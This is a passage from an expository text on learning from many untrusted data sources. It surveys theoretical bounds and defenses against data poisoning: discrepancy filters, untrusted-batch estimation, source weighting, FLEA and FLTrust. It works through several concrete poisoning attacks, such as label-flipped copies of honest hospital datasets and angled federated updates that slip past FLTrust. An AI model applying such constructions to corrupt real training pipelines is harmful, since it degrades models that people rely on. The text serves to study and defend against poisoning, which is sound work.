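The adversary succeeds against a rarer pattern. If 3% of patients have the pattern, the honest hospitals hold about 480 copies, which is usually fewer than the 508 wrong ones. ERM then returns a model that is wrong about all these patients, so its error is 3%. With these numbers, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 10%. Without the filter, the same four hospitals could push the error close to 25%. The adversary can't control how common a pattern is, but real data contain many patterns, so it can look for one with a suitable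 frequency.

This attack can cause an error of at most about α/(1 − α) times the threshold. The threshold falls as 1/√m, so with 100,000 records per hospital the largest error is about 0.3%. This filter therefore does let through an error that grows with α and falls only as 1/√m, so the second term in Theorem 1 is not just a by-product of the proof.

Backdoored data can also pass the threshold. If a hospital replaces 5% of its honest records, any model's average loss on that hospital's data changes by at most 0.05, whatever the new records contain. Honest hospitals in the example differ by a few hundredths, so the altered dataset would normally stay below 0.13 even if all 50 new records carried a trigger.

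### How fast the error falls

When s falls as 1/√m, the excess risk of the filter against a fixed-set adversary is, with constants and logarithms dropped, of order

1/√(km) + α/√m.

The first term is the rate for a learner that knows which k sources are honest and trains on their merged data. The second is the error added by not knowing which sources are honest. If every source is honest, the filter's rate reduces to 1/√(Nm), the same as for merging. Konstantinov and colleagues point out that the best known rates for Byzantine-robust gradient descent contain the same two terms.

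The table compares these expressions for N = 20 and α = 0.2 with 1/√m, the rate for a source that trains alone.

| Samples per source (m) | Filter, fixed-set adversary | Filter, flexible-set adversary | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.0032 |

These figures show how the bounds scale and are not error rates. A hundredfold increase in m divides each figure by ten, but the constants and logarithms left out of the figures are large. For the class of two models at m = 1,000, the full bound is about 10%, seven times the 0.014 in the table. Richer classes have even larger bounds.

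### Whether an honest party should join

In every row, the fixed-set figure is 45% of the figure for training alone. By this measure, a hospital that pools its data with 15 honest hospitals and four malicious ones does as well as it would alone with about five times as many records. If all 20 hospitals were honest, it would do as well as it would alone with 20 times as many. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that when α is reasonably small, sharing data benefits every honest party, even if some of the others are malicious.

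How small α has to be depends on the constants. In Theorem 1, the first term has a factor of 2, as does the ERM bound for training alone, while the second term has a factor of 6α. If we keep these constants and drop only the logarithms, the bound for joining is 0.25 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.85 times the bound for training alone. With five poisoned hospitals out of 20, the ratio reaches 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. Joining could still help, since these are upper bounds and the actual errors may be much smaller.

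### When the adversary picks its sources after seeing the data

Against a flexible-set adversary, the proof requires uniform convergence to hold at once on every set of k sources that the adversary might leave unchanged. There are 4,845 ways to choose 16 hospitals out of 20. The number of such sets grows exponentially with N, and this cancels the advantage of having more honest records. The resulting rate is

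1/√(km) + α^(1/4)/√m.

For α = 0.2, the fourth root is about 0.67, so the table shows only a slight advantage over training alone. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root is an artifact of their proof. Estimating the number of sets more tightly in the same argument already replaces it with √α, apart from a logarithm. With few sources, the difference is modest. In the class of two models, for example, counting all 4,845 sets raises the bound from about 10% to about 12%.

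### More sources cannot replace more samples per source

With a fixed share of poisoned sources, adding more sources shrinks only the term 1/√(km). Theorem 3 of Konstantinov and colleagues shows that this is not just a weakness of their filter. For any non-trivial class, any N and m, and any learner at all, including one that keeps full track of the sources, there are a distribution on which the best model makes no errors and a fixed-set adversary A such that

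P( R(L(A(S′))) > α/(8m) ) > 1/20.

The construction again uses a common point and a rare point, but the rare point now has probability α/(2m). All N original datasets together contain it αN/2 times on average. With probability above 3/20, it appears at most αN times, in which case at most αN honest sources have it. The adversary controls αN sources, so it can copy each of these sources' datasets in full, flipping only the rare point's label. It fills any of its remaining datasets with correctly labelled copies of the common point.

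In the hospital example, the rare pattern now affects one patient in 10,000. Perhaps two of the 16 honest hospitals have treated one such patient each, and both patients died. The adversary submits copies of these two hospitals' datasets, changing only the two patients' outcomes to survival. The learner can detect the two near-identical pairs, but it cannot determine which dataset in each pair is the copy. It would have received the same collection of datasets if the patients had survived and the adversary had reported deaths.

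With 20,000 hospitals instead of 20 and the same poisoned fraction, about 1,600 honest hospitals would hold a record of the pattern, and the adversary would control 4,000. The lower bound on the error would stay at α/(8m), or 0.0025% for m = 1,000. Without an adversary, the error would fall as 1/(Nm), so adding hospitals would help as much as adding records per hospital. Adding hospitals also helps if the number of poisoned ones is fixed. With four malicious hospitals among 2,000, α is 0.002 and the lower bound falls by a factor of 100.

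A second part of the theorem covers the case where even the best model makes errors. For a class of VC dimension d ≥ 2, the excess risk exceeds

√(d/(1280Nm)) + α/(16m)

with probability above 1/64, for some distribution and some fixed-set adversary. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from Nm records, and the second is the cost of the poison.

### The gap between the bounds

The upper bound contains α/√m and the lower bound α/m. For α = 0.2 and m = 1,000, these terms are 0.0063 and 0.0002, which differ by a factor of about 32, and that factor grows as √m. Either bound can be close to the truth, depending on whether some model in the class fits the honest data perfectly.

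If one does, a different learner gets close to α/m. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) studies sources whose inputs may follow different distributions but whose correct labels all come from one model in the class. Qiao's algorithm centers on a search for a model that makes no errors on at least nine tenths of the sources. When the sources share a distribution, the learner can likewise choose the model that fits the most whole datasets without error.

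The true model fits all k honest sources, so the chosen model fits at least k sources. At most αN of these are poisoned, which leaves at least (1 − 2α)N honest sources on which it makes no errors. A model with risk ε gets through M honest records without an error with probability (1 − ε)^M, or roughly e^(−εM). Allowing for every possible set of honest sources and every model in the class gives a risk of order

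d/(Nm) + α/m,

apart from logarithms, as long as α stays well below one half. The second term matches Theorem 3.

The attack with 127 wrong labels per dataset fails against this learner, which chooses the model that fits the most hospitals. Each honest hospital has about 30 patients with the pattern, so the wrong model makes errors at all 16 honest hospitals and fits only the four poisoned ones, while the true model fits the 16 honest ones. Under the filter, the four poisoned hospitals could outweigh the others because ERM counts records.

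Medical outcomes are noisy, however, and no model predicts every death. Suppose a group of patients have the same measurements, and their true death rate is either 50.5% or 49.5%. The learner has to predict the more common outcome. A hospital with 1,000 such patients will record about 505 deaths in the first case and 495 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 16. The two distributions of this count overlap by about three quarters. An adversary who controls a fifth of the hospitals can choose their counts so that the mix of counts across all the hospitals looks the same in both cases. The learner then can't tell the two cases apart, however many hospitals there are, and the wrong choice gives an excess risk of one percentage point. For small α, the difference in death rates that an adversary can hide this way is proportional to α/√m.

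Qiao and Valiant had proved a lower bound of this order for the related task of estimating a distribution from batches of samples. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, build on that work and give an upper bound for binary classification of order

α√(log(1/α)/m)

for α up to 0.4, which they describe as optimal up to logarithmic factors. For noisy data, then, α/√m is the right order, and the lower bound of α/m is too optimistic.

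Jain and Orlitsky's result also improves on the pairwise filter. For a class of VC dimension d, the bound of Konstantinov and colleagues contains a term of order α√(d/m), while Jain and Orlitsky's bound does not depend on d. The pairwise filter has to allow for the largest difference that any model shows between two honest datasets, which grows with √d, but for any single model, nearly all honest sources lie much closer to the truth than that.

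Jain and Orlitsky test one event at a time, such as a death that a given model fails to predict. They compute how often the event occurs in each source and take the median over the sources. A source within about √(log(1/α)/m) of the median gets a score of zero, and any other source gets the square of its distance from the median. While an event's total score is too high, the algorithm removes one source at a time at random, with probability proportional to its score. Each removed source has at least a 95% probability of being poisoned, so the algorithm keeps most of the honest ones.

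This works only with many sources. The theorem requires N to be at least of order d log(m/α)/α². For a linear classifier on 22 measurements (d = 23), with α = 0.2 and m = 1,000, that expression is about 4,900 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so a network of 20 hospitals is far too small.

### What the comparisons cost

The discrepancy is a maximum over all models in the class, but a learner can find it by training a classifier, as Lampert explains. Take two datasets of equal size, flip all the labels in Sᵢ, merge it with Sⱼ, and look for the model with the lowest training error on the result. A model's error on the flipped dataset is 1 − R̂ᵢ(h), so its error on the merged data is

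½(1 − R̂ᵢ(h)) + ½R̂ⱼ(h).

One minus twice this error equals R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h), so the lowest training error gives the largest difference. The two datasets disagree strongly if a classifier can separate the flipped records from the others, and agree if it can do no better than chance. Because the definition uses an absolute value, a second run with the other dataset flipped is needed unless the class contains the opposite of every model in it.

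Twenty hospitals form 190 pairs, so the filter needs at least 190 training runs before the real training starts. Each run should find the true minimum, which is often infeasible. A run that misses the best model underestimates the discrepancy, and the filter may then keep a poisoned source.

The alternatives are no more practical. Qiao's algorithm tries sets of sources one after another and takes exponential time. Qiao conjectures that any algorithm whose data requirement grows more slowly than the number of sources must take more than polynomial time. Jain and Orlitsky's general method is not constructive. They give a polynomial-time version for classifiers that label a single number by whether it falls in one of a few intervals, but it needs about √m/α times as many sources.

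The threshold is a further obstacle in practice. For a class of VC dimension d, Konstantinov and colleagues use

s(m, δ) = C√(d/m) + √(2 log(2/δ)/m),

where C is a universal constant that they do not specify. Suppose that C is 1. For 20 hospitals, a linear classifier on 22 measurements and δ = 0.05, the threshold is then about 17.3/√m. With 1,000 records per hospital, it is 0.55, and a discrepancy of 0.5 like that of the poisoned hospitals in the example would no longer stand out. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would take about 120,000 records from each hospital, while the 21 hospitals in the Brazilian study had about 800 on average. For a neural network with a VC dimension of one million, the threshold would stay above 1 until each source held more than four million records.

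When the loss lies between 0 and 1, no discrepancy can exceed 1. For a linear classifier, the filter's threshold reaches 1 at about 300 records per hospital. With fewer records, the threshold is above 1, so every dataset passes, however badly poisoned, and the learner merges them all.

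## Many sources with few samples each

The pairwise filter works only if each dataset is large enough to be judged on its own. Many networks instead have millions of sources, such as phone users, with a few dozen samples each. A learner can't tell whether any one of these sources is honest, but it can measure how much the sources vary as a group.

### One sample per source

When each source contributes only one record (m = 1), grouping records by source doesn't help, because the N datasets carry the same information as one merged dataset of N records. An adversary that controls a fraction α of the sources controls the same fraction of the records. The limits for a single poisoned dataset therefore apply, and the worst-case error stays proportional to α no matter how many sources there are. Knowing which source a record came from could still help if the learner had outside information about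 that source, but the data alone give no reason to trust one source over another.

With larger batches, the learner can test whether the differences between batches are consistent with honest data. Honest batches consist of independent draws from one distribution, which determines how much they should differ from each other.

### The untrusted-batches model

Qiao and Valiant (2017) studied the simplest version of this problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. One of their examples is a phone keyboard that learns which words people mean when they make a given typo. No single user supplies nearly enough data to learn this, and some users may want to sabotage the suggestions. Qiao and Valiant compare such sabotage to "Google bombing", which by September 2006 had made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

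In their model, an unknown distribution p assigns probabilities to v possible values, such as words. Each of N sources supplies a batch of m samples. The samples in an honest batch are independent draws from a distribution within a distance η of p, so honest sources may differ slightly. A fixed-set adversary reads the honest batches and then fills the other αN batches with anything it likes. The learner has to return an estimate p̂ that is close to p in total variation:

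TV(p, p̂) = max |p(S) − p̂(S)|, with the maximum over all events S.

An event is any set of values, for instance all words that begin with "th".

If η = 0, merging leaves an error of order α. Qiao and Valiant's algorithm uses the batches to reduce this to order α/√m if α is below 1/900 and N is at least of order (v + m)/α². They also prove that no algorithm can improve on α/√m by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. When honest sources differ, this adds an unavoidable error of order η.

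The number of possible values affects how many sources the learner needs but does not appear in the final error. With only one honest source, a learner would have an error of order √(v/m), where v is the number of possible values and m is the number of samples, so it would learn almost nothing about a distribution over 10,000 words from 100 samples.

### A coin tossed in batches

When v = 2, the unknown distribution describes a coin that lands heads with probability p. Suppose that each source tosses the coin 100 times, that α = 0.1, and that there are so many sources that the total over the honest ones has almost no sampling error.

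If the coin never lands heads and the poisoned sources report only heads, the merged data show 10% heads, a bias of 0.1. If the coin is fair, the same attack produces 55% heads. A learner given α can correct part of the bias, but 55% is consistent with any p from 0.50 to 0.61. Guessing the midpoint minimizes the worst-case error, which is still 0.056.

The batches make this attack obvious. A fair coin gives an honest source 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, while the poisoned sources report 100. To look plausible, the poisoned counts have to stay within a few standard deviations of 50. Reporting 60 heads shifts the overall frequency by 0.01. Reporting 70 shifts it by 0.02, but an honest source would get 70 or more heads in only about one in 25,000 batches.

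An adversary can avoid detection entirely if it accepts a smaller shift. Suppose that p is either 0.493 or 0.507. The number of heads in an honest batch then follows one of two slightly different histograms. For each count from 0 to 100, the adversary takes the larger of the two probabilities and multiplies it by 0.9. The results sum to 1 and form a target histogram. For either coin, the honest sources contribute 0.9 times their own histogram, which never exceeds the target, and the adversary supplies the rest with its 10% of the batches. If p = 0.493, the adversary's batches average about 56 heads. The learner sees the same histogram for both coins, so its estimate is wrong by at least 0.007 for one of them. Qiao and Valiant prove their lower bound with this construction.

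By the same calculation, with m = 1 or 2 tosses per source, the unavoidable error is 0.056, the same as with merged data. It falls to 0.023 with ten tosses per source and to 0.0007 with 10,000.

The square root comes from the spread of the counts. If two nearly fair coins differ by γ in their probability of heads, their average counts over m flips differ by γm, while the standard deviation of a count is about √m/2. The two histograms of counts therefore differ by roughly γ√m in total variation. An adversary who controls a fraction α of the batches can hide a difference of about α between histograms, so it can hide a γ of about α/√m.

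### Filtering batches in polynomial time

When samples can take thousands of possible values, comparing whole batches is of little use. If 10,000 words are equally likely, a batch of 100 samples contains at most 100 of them, so even an honest batch's empirical distribution has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the truth. For one fixed event, though, the learner can treat each sample as a coin flip that records whether the event occurred, and the event's frequency in an honest batch of m samples is usually within a few multiples of 1/(2√m) of its true probability.

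Qiao and Valiant's algorithm does this for every event and then looks for a distribution that fits all the estimates. There are 2^v events, or about a million for 20 values, so the method is far too slow for a vocabulary. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) reduced the running time to quasi-polynomial, which is less than exponential but more than any fixed power of the problem size. At about the same time, *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm.

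Let fᵢ(S) be the share of source i's samples that fall in the event S, and let f(S) be the average of these shares over the sources that remain. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Look for the event whose shares fᵢ(S) vary most across the sources, compared with the variance f(S)(1 − f(S))/m that independent sampling would produce.
2. If the excess is small, stop, merge the remaining batches and return their frequencies.
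3. Otherwise, remove some of the sources that lie far from the median on this event, and return to step 1.

Step 3 uses the same random removal as Jain and Orlitsky's later method for classification. The variance test makes the search efficient. In the coin example, a fair coin has a sampling variance of 0.0025. If the poisoned sources all report 70 heads, the observed variance is 2.3 times the expected variance, and if they all report 60, it is 1.26 times. The expected variance hardly changes because these attacks move the overall frequency of heads only to 0.52 and 0.51. Even the perfectly hidden attack raises the variance by about 12%. In that case, the learner can tell that some batches are poisoned, but not whether they push the estimate up or down.

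The algorithm can't just pick the event with the largest variance. Even without poisoning, an event with probability 0.5 has about 25 times the variance of one with probability 0.01, so the algorithm would usually pick a common event rather than a poisoned one.

Step 1 still seems to require a search over 2^v events. Jain and Orlitsky avoid this with two v × v matrices. C is the observed covariance matrix of the frequencies across sources, and C₀ is the covariance matrix that independent sampling from the merged frequencies would produce. If x is a vector with a 1 for each value in S and a 0 for every other value, then

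xᵀ(C − C₀)x = observed variance of S − expected variance of S.

No known fast algorithm finds the exact maximum over all such vectors, but an approximation algorithm by Alon and Naor finds an event whose gap is at least 56% of the largest. This is enough, because if that gap is small, the largest gap is small too.

For α up to 0.4, and with N at least of order v/(α² log(1/α)), the estimate has an error of order

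α√(log(1/α)/m).

The logarithm raises the α/√m limit by a factor of about 1.5 at α = 0.1 and about 2.1 at α = 0.01. With fewer sources, the error is of order √(v/(Nm)), the usual error for learning a distribution from Nm honest samples.

The proven constant is too large to be useful for small batches. In the coin example, the theorem guarantees only a total variation error below about 0.76, which is far worse than merging achieves. Jain and Orlitsky's simulations on synthetic data are more encouraging. With 1,000 samples per source and α = 0.4, the algorithm's error was close to that of an oracle given the list of batches to ignore, and orders of magnitude below that of merging. The algorithm still worked at α = 0.49, and it ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop.

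The most damaging attacks in these simulations used distributions at an intermediate distance from the true one. The algorithm easily removed more distant distributions, and closer ones did little harm. As the number of sources grew, the oracle's error kept falling, while the algorithm's levelled off, as the lower bound implies it must.

The variance test relies heavily on honest sources having the same distribution and on samples within a batch being independent. Suppose honest sources have slightly different coins, whose probabilities of heads have a standard deviation of 0.05 around one half. These differences alone double the observed variance, which is almost as large an increase as the attack with 70 heads causes. A phone user who repeats the same phrase has a similar effect, because the samples in that batch are not independent. Jain and Orlitsky can adjust the algorithm to allow honest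 distributions within η of p, which adds an error of order η, but they still assume that samples within a batch are independent.

### From distributions to classifiers

A learner cannot learn a distribution in total variation when patient records include continuous measurements. However many samples it has, it cannot distinguish a uniform distribution over an interval from one over a large enough random set of points in that interval. In *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky therefore consider only the events that matter for the models in H, such as a death that a given model fails to predict.

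If the frequency of every such event in the filtered data is within γ of the correct value, then ERM on these data has an excess risk of at most 4γ. In merged data the adversary can keep γ at order α, but filtering by batch reduces it to order α√(log(1/α)/m), so the rate for distributions carries over to classification. Because a class can contain infinitely many models, the proof uses a finite set of events chosen so that every other event nearly coincides with one of them on the received data.

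The proofs assume that all honest batches come from exactly the same distribution, though Jain and Orlitsky note that small differences can be handled. The fast matrix search does not carry over directly because it relies on every set of values counting as an event.

### Regression from batches

In regression, the learner predicts a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. Recent results cover both a poisoned minority and a poisoned majority. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) treats each recorded run of a linear dynamical system as a batch and assumes an adversary can corrupt a minority of whole runs. Its method divides the runs into groups and limits the influence of corrupted groups with a geometric median, a form of median for vectors. Poisoning adds an error of order √α. The method allows heavy-tailed noise in the honest runs, but the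 poisoned fraction it tolerates shrinks with the square of the system's dimension.

Once half or more of the sources are poisoned, no learner can be sure of a single answer, because the poisoned sources can imitate an honest population with a different truth. A learner can still return a short list of candidates that contains a good one. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, do this for honest records of the form

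y = β·x + noise,

where x holds d measurements and β is the unknown vector of coefficients. Write ρ = k/N for the honest share. If ρ = 0.1, the poisoned sources can form nine groups, each as consistent as the honest one, so the list needs about ten candidates.

The computational difficulty of this problem depends on the batch size m. For m = 1, the running time of known algorithms grows exponentially with 1/ρ, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable for broad classes of algorithms. Once m reaches the order of d, the problem becomes easy because one honest source has enough data to estimate β. A 2023 algorithm by Das and others covered part of the range in between, but it needed about 1/ρ samples per source, or 100 if one source in 100 is honest.

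The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs only about (1/ρ)^c samples per source, for any constant c > 0. With ρ = 0.01 and c = ½, this is 10 samples instead of 100, ignoring constant factors that grow as c shrinks. In return, the number of sources must rise by a power of d and m that grows with 1/c.

Their algorithm computes the average of yx in each batch. If the measurements are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, the expected value of this average in an honest batch is β. The honest averages therefore cluster around β, and the algorithm finds a list of possible cluster centres. For each candidate b, it replaces y with y − b·x and repeats the procedure. If b was close to β, the vector left to estimate, β − b, is at most half as long as β, so the next round is less noisy.

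Each round multiplies the number of candidates, so the algorithm has to prune the list. It keeps a candidate only if there is a group of about ρN sources for which it fits nearly all the batches better than any distant candidate does. The algorithm can use smaller batches because of assumptions about the honest inputs. Their higher moments must be bounded, which keeps extreme averages rare and makes it harder for poisoned batches to pull a cluster's centre away. Gaussian inputs meet this condition, but heavy-tailed ones may not. The honest sources must also share the same input distribution, β and noise level.

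The algorithm does not identify which candidate is right. A hospital that trusts its own records could use them to test the candidates, since choosing among ten fixed models requires far fewer patients than estimating all d coefficients.

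## Source filters and weights in practice

A learner with some trusted records can also use them before training to decide how much each source should count. The method in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) starts from a reference dataset, typically a few hundred records that the learner collected or checked itself. It weights each source by how closely that source's data match the reference data, and it assumes nothing about how many sources are corrupted.

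### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Write S₀ for the reference dataset, mᵢ for the number of samples from source i and wᵢ for its weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The learner trains by minimizing the weighted loss Σᵢ wᵢR̂ᵢ(h), so a source with zero weight has no influence. To find the weights, it first minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ d(Sᵢ, S₀) + λ√(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

where d is the discrepancy and λ is a positive constant.

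The first term is low when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second is low when the weight is spread over many records. The quantity 1/Σᵢ(wᵢ²/mᵢ) serves as an effective sample size. For 20 hospitals with 1,000 records each, it is 20,000 with equal weights and 1,000 if one hospital has all the weight. Both terms come from an upper bound on the excess risk. The bound also has a term for the complexity of the class, but Konstantinov and Lampert leave it out because it hardly depends on the weights.

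If λ is very large, only the second term matters, so the best weights are proportional to mᵢ and the learner trains on the merged data. As λ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the source closest to the trusted data. Konstantinov and Lampert include the trusted data among the sources, and its discrepancy from itself is zero, so in this case the learner trains on the trusted data alone. They choose λ by cross-validation, training with different values and testing on held-out parts of the trusted data.

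Between these extremes, setting the derivatives to zero gives

wᵢ proportional to mᵢ · max(0, μ − d(Sᵢ, S₀)),

with the cutoff μ chosen so that Σᵢ mᵢ · max(0, μ − d(Sᵢ, S₀))² = λ². A source's weight therefore falls in a straight line as its discrepancy grows, and reaches zero at μ. Suppose that 16 honest hospitals have a discrepancy of 0.05 from the reference set and four poisoned ones have 0.5. The constants in the bound suggest a λ of about 4.4 for a 5% failure probability, which puts the cutoff at about 0.085. The poisoned hospitals get no weight. If they reduced their discrepancy to 0.07, each would get a little under half the weight of an honest hospital.

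Sources that cannot share their data can compute their own discrepancies if the learner sends them the reference set. A malicious source could report a discrepancy of zero, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the computation on trusted hardware. If the reference set must also stay private, the server can ask each source for gradients and use them to search for the model with the largest loss difference, but a Byzantine source could falsify its gradients.

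### Product reviews and animal pictures

In their first experiments, Konstantinov and Lampert classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Nobody had tampered with these data, but reviews of a USB drive may be of little use for learning to classify reviews of a novel. They treated each of 957 products as a source with 100 labelled reviews and took each product in turn as the target. Weighting misclassified 28.9% of the target's test reviews on average, compared with 30.1% for training on the target's own 100 reviews and 31.2% for merging.

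The second set of experiments used corrupted data. Konstantinov and Lampert split 30,000 animal pictures into 60 groups of 500, one of which served as the reference set. They then corrupted some of the other 59 sources in one of six ways:

- giving every picture a positive label
- shuffling the labels
- shuffling the input features
- blurring the pictures
- setting 30% of the pixels to black or white
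- swapping the red and blue channels

For each corruption, they trained linear classifiers to recognize 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. This gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources, with 100 runs each. The table shows the number of comparisons in which weighting was better by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

| Corrupted sources (of 59) | Weighting better than merging | Weighting better than reference set alone |
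|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 505 |
| 30 | 370 | 487 |
| 50 | 468 | 442 |
| 55 | 479 | 325 |
| 59 | 484 | 0 |

By the same standard, weighting was never worse than either alternative. With no corrupted sources, it matched merging, and with 59, it matched the reference set alone, which is the best possible result when every other source is corrupted.

Merging worked better against some corruptions than others. When 20 sources gave every picture a positive label, weighting was clearly better than merging for 82 of the 85 attributes. When 20 sources shuffled their labels, it was better for 51, probably because random errors, unlike a consistent bias, partly cancel out. None of the corruptions was designed to keep a source below the cutoff, so the experiments do not show how well weighting works against an adversary who knows the method.

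### FLEA: ranking sources without trusted data

Often there is no trusted dataset. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) compares the sources with each other, as the theoretical discrepancy filter does, but ranks them instead of using a fixed threshold. It is also designed to stop poisoned sources from making a model unfair.

Their fairness measure is demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in two groups. If a model approves loans for 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15 and the fairness score is 85%. An attack on fairness need not affect accuracy. If a source swaps the recorded gender of all its customers and the model does not use gender as an input, every model's error on that source stays the same, so the discrepancy does too. FLEA therefore adds two measures:

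- Disparity is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's fairness gap on one dataset and on the other. The gap has a sign, so swapping the genders reverses it.
- Disbalance is the difference between the two datasets in the share of records that belong to one of the groups.

The filter then works as follows:

1. For every pair of sources, add up the discrepancy, disparity and disbalance to get a dissimilarity score.
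2. For each source, sort its scores, including the zero for its comparison with itself, and take the one just past the middle. With five sources this is the third smallest, and with 20 it is the eleventh.
3. Keep the sources for which this value is lowest, three out of five or 11 out of 20, and merge their data for training.

Suppose two of five sources are poisoned. Each honest source has small scores with itself and the other two honest sources, so its third-smallest score is small. A poisoned source that differs strongly from the honest ones has at most two small scores, one with itself and one with the other poisoned source. Its third-smallest score is therefore large, and it ranks behind the honest sources.

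FLEA drops nine of the 20 hospitals even if all of them are honest, which raises by about 35% an error bound that scales as one over the square root of the sample size. Dropping hospitals can also concentrate mild poison. If four poisoned hospitals submit slightly altered copies of a typical honest dataset, all four can be among the 11 that remain, so their share of the training data rises from 20% to 36%.

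Iofinova and colleagues prove that this mild poison does little harm when the datasets are large. If more than half of the sources are clean and m is large enough, then against any fixed-set adversary, with high probability, every model's error and fairness gap on the filtered data are within order 1/√m of their true values, up to logarithmic factors. If the clean sources' distributions differ from the target by up to η in total variation, the bound grows by a term of order η.

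To test FLEA, Iofinova and colleagues split each of four standard datasets into five sources and manipulated two of the five. They also used US census data with 51 sources, roughly one per state, which differ naturally. The table gives the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness, in percent, over 11 scenarios. Ten involved manipulations, such as flipping labels or genders, and one left the data unchanged. The last column gives the results for a learner that is told which sources are clean.

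| Dataset (manipulated sources) | Merging | Majority vote of separate models | FLEA | Clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2 of 5) | 66.2 / 77.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 70.2 / 97.9 | 70.3 / 98.2 |
| COMPAS (2 of 5) | 63.1 / 78.9 | 64.9 / 87.1 | 65.9 / 94.5 | 66.2 / 96.2 |
| German credit (2 of 5) | 58.0 / 78.7 | 61.9 / 62.3 | 65.9 / 93.4 | 67.3 / 94.4 |
| Census (20 of 51) | 71.2 / 73.4 | 71.9 / 81.7 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 75.3 / 99.7 |
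| Census (25 of 51) | 58.2 / 73.9 | 65.8 / 60.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

The theoretical discrepancy filter improved on merging only for Adult, the largest of the four split datasets, where it raised accuracy to 69.3% and left fairness unchanged. On the other datasets, its threshold was too high to exclude enough sources to make a difference. FLEA came close to the clean-source results even on German credit, which has only 1,000 records in total. However, the manipulations were not adapted to FLEA's scores. FLEA's theorem covers adaptive attacks, but only above an unspecified sample size.

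FLEA trains two classifiers for each pair of sources, or 2,550 for the 51 census sources. Iofinova and colleagues expect it to be too slow for thousands of sources without some form of random sampling.

### Why one half is the limit

Iofinova and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution once half the sources are harmful. Suppose that every patient has the same measurements, but hospitals 1 to 10 report that all their patients died, and hospitals 11 to 20 report that all of theirs survived. Either the first ten hospitals are honest and an adversary wrote the other ten datasets, or the other way round.

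As in the two-point example, the learner receives the same data in both cases and returns the same model. Here its error rates in the two cases sum to one, so in at least one case the error is 50% or more, no better than tossing a coin. Adding records or hospitals does not help, because the adversary can match them. Knowing that exactly half of the hospitals are poisoned does not help either, since that is true in both cases.

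If only eight of 20 hospitals are honest, the adversary can use eight of its 12 to imitate an honest group with the opposite outcome and fill the other four with any data. With only nine poisoned hospitals, the adversary can no longer match the honest group this way, because only the honest group can contain 11 hospitals whose data agree.

Trusted data also break the symmetry. In this extreme example, a single trusted record shows which ten hospitals are lying. If the two groups disagree only about a pattern found in one patient in eight, the chance that none of 100 trusted records contains it is below one in 600,000. That chance rises to about 5% for a pattern found in 3% of patients. For one found in 0.1%, it is 90%, so the learner usually still can't tell which group is lying.

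Once half the sources are poisoned, the size of the trusted set therefore limits how rare a pattern the learner can get right, however many untrusted records it has. The untrusted data are still useful, because a hundred trusted records may be too few to train a good neural network but enough to test which group of hospitals' data produced the better one.

### FLTrust: checking the direction of updates

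*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to federated learning. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and in each round computes its own update g₀ from it, just as a client would. It then compares the direction of each client's update gᵢ with that of g₀.

The measure is the cosine cᵢ of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Each client's trust score is cᵢ or zero, whichever is larger. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, and then takes the average weighted by trust:

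g = Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ) · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ).

A client that reverses its honest update will usually get a weight of zero, and one that multiplies its update by a million gains nothing. The remaining option is to push sideways, perpendicular to the server's update g₀. An update at an angle φ to g₀ gets a weight of cos φ, and its sideways part is sin φ times the length of g₀. The weight times the sideways part is largest at 45°, where the client still gets about 71% of the maximum weight.

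Every update that keeps some weight has the same length as g₀ and lies within 90° of it, so the average is at most as long as g₀ and also lies within 90° of it. Even if every client is malicious, they cannot move the model against the server's own direction. The convergence theorem of Cao and colleagues therefore holds for any number of malicious clients. It bounds the final distance from the best parameters by a term of order √(p/m₀), where p is the number of parameters and m₀ the number of root records.

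This bound does not depend on the amount of client data, so the theorem guarantees no better rate than training on the root data alone. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, one local step per round, and the same distribution for the root and client data. Cao and colleagues trained a convolutional network on digits, but its loss is not strongly convex, and it has more than 100,000 parameters for 100 root records. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, point out that FLTrust has no convergence guarantee when clients' data differ. Their method also uses a root dataset, but it shifts divergent updates towards the server's direction, whereas FLTrust reduces their weight.

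The evidence for FLTrust is therefore mainly experimental. Cao and colleagues tested it on six datasets with 30 to 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and 100 root records. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, federated averaging had an error of 16% without an attack. Under an attack designed to defeat trimmed means and medians, the error was 81% for federated averaging, at least 72% for those two rules, and only 20% for FLTrust. FLTrust's error was also at most 20% under an attack optimized against it.

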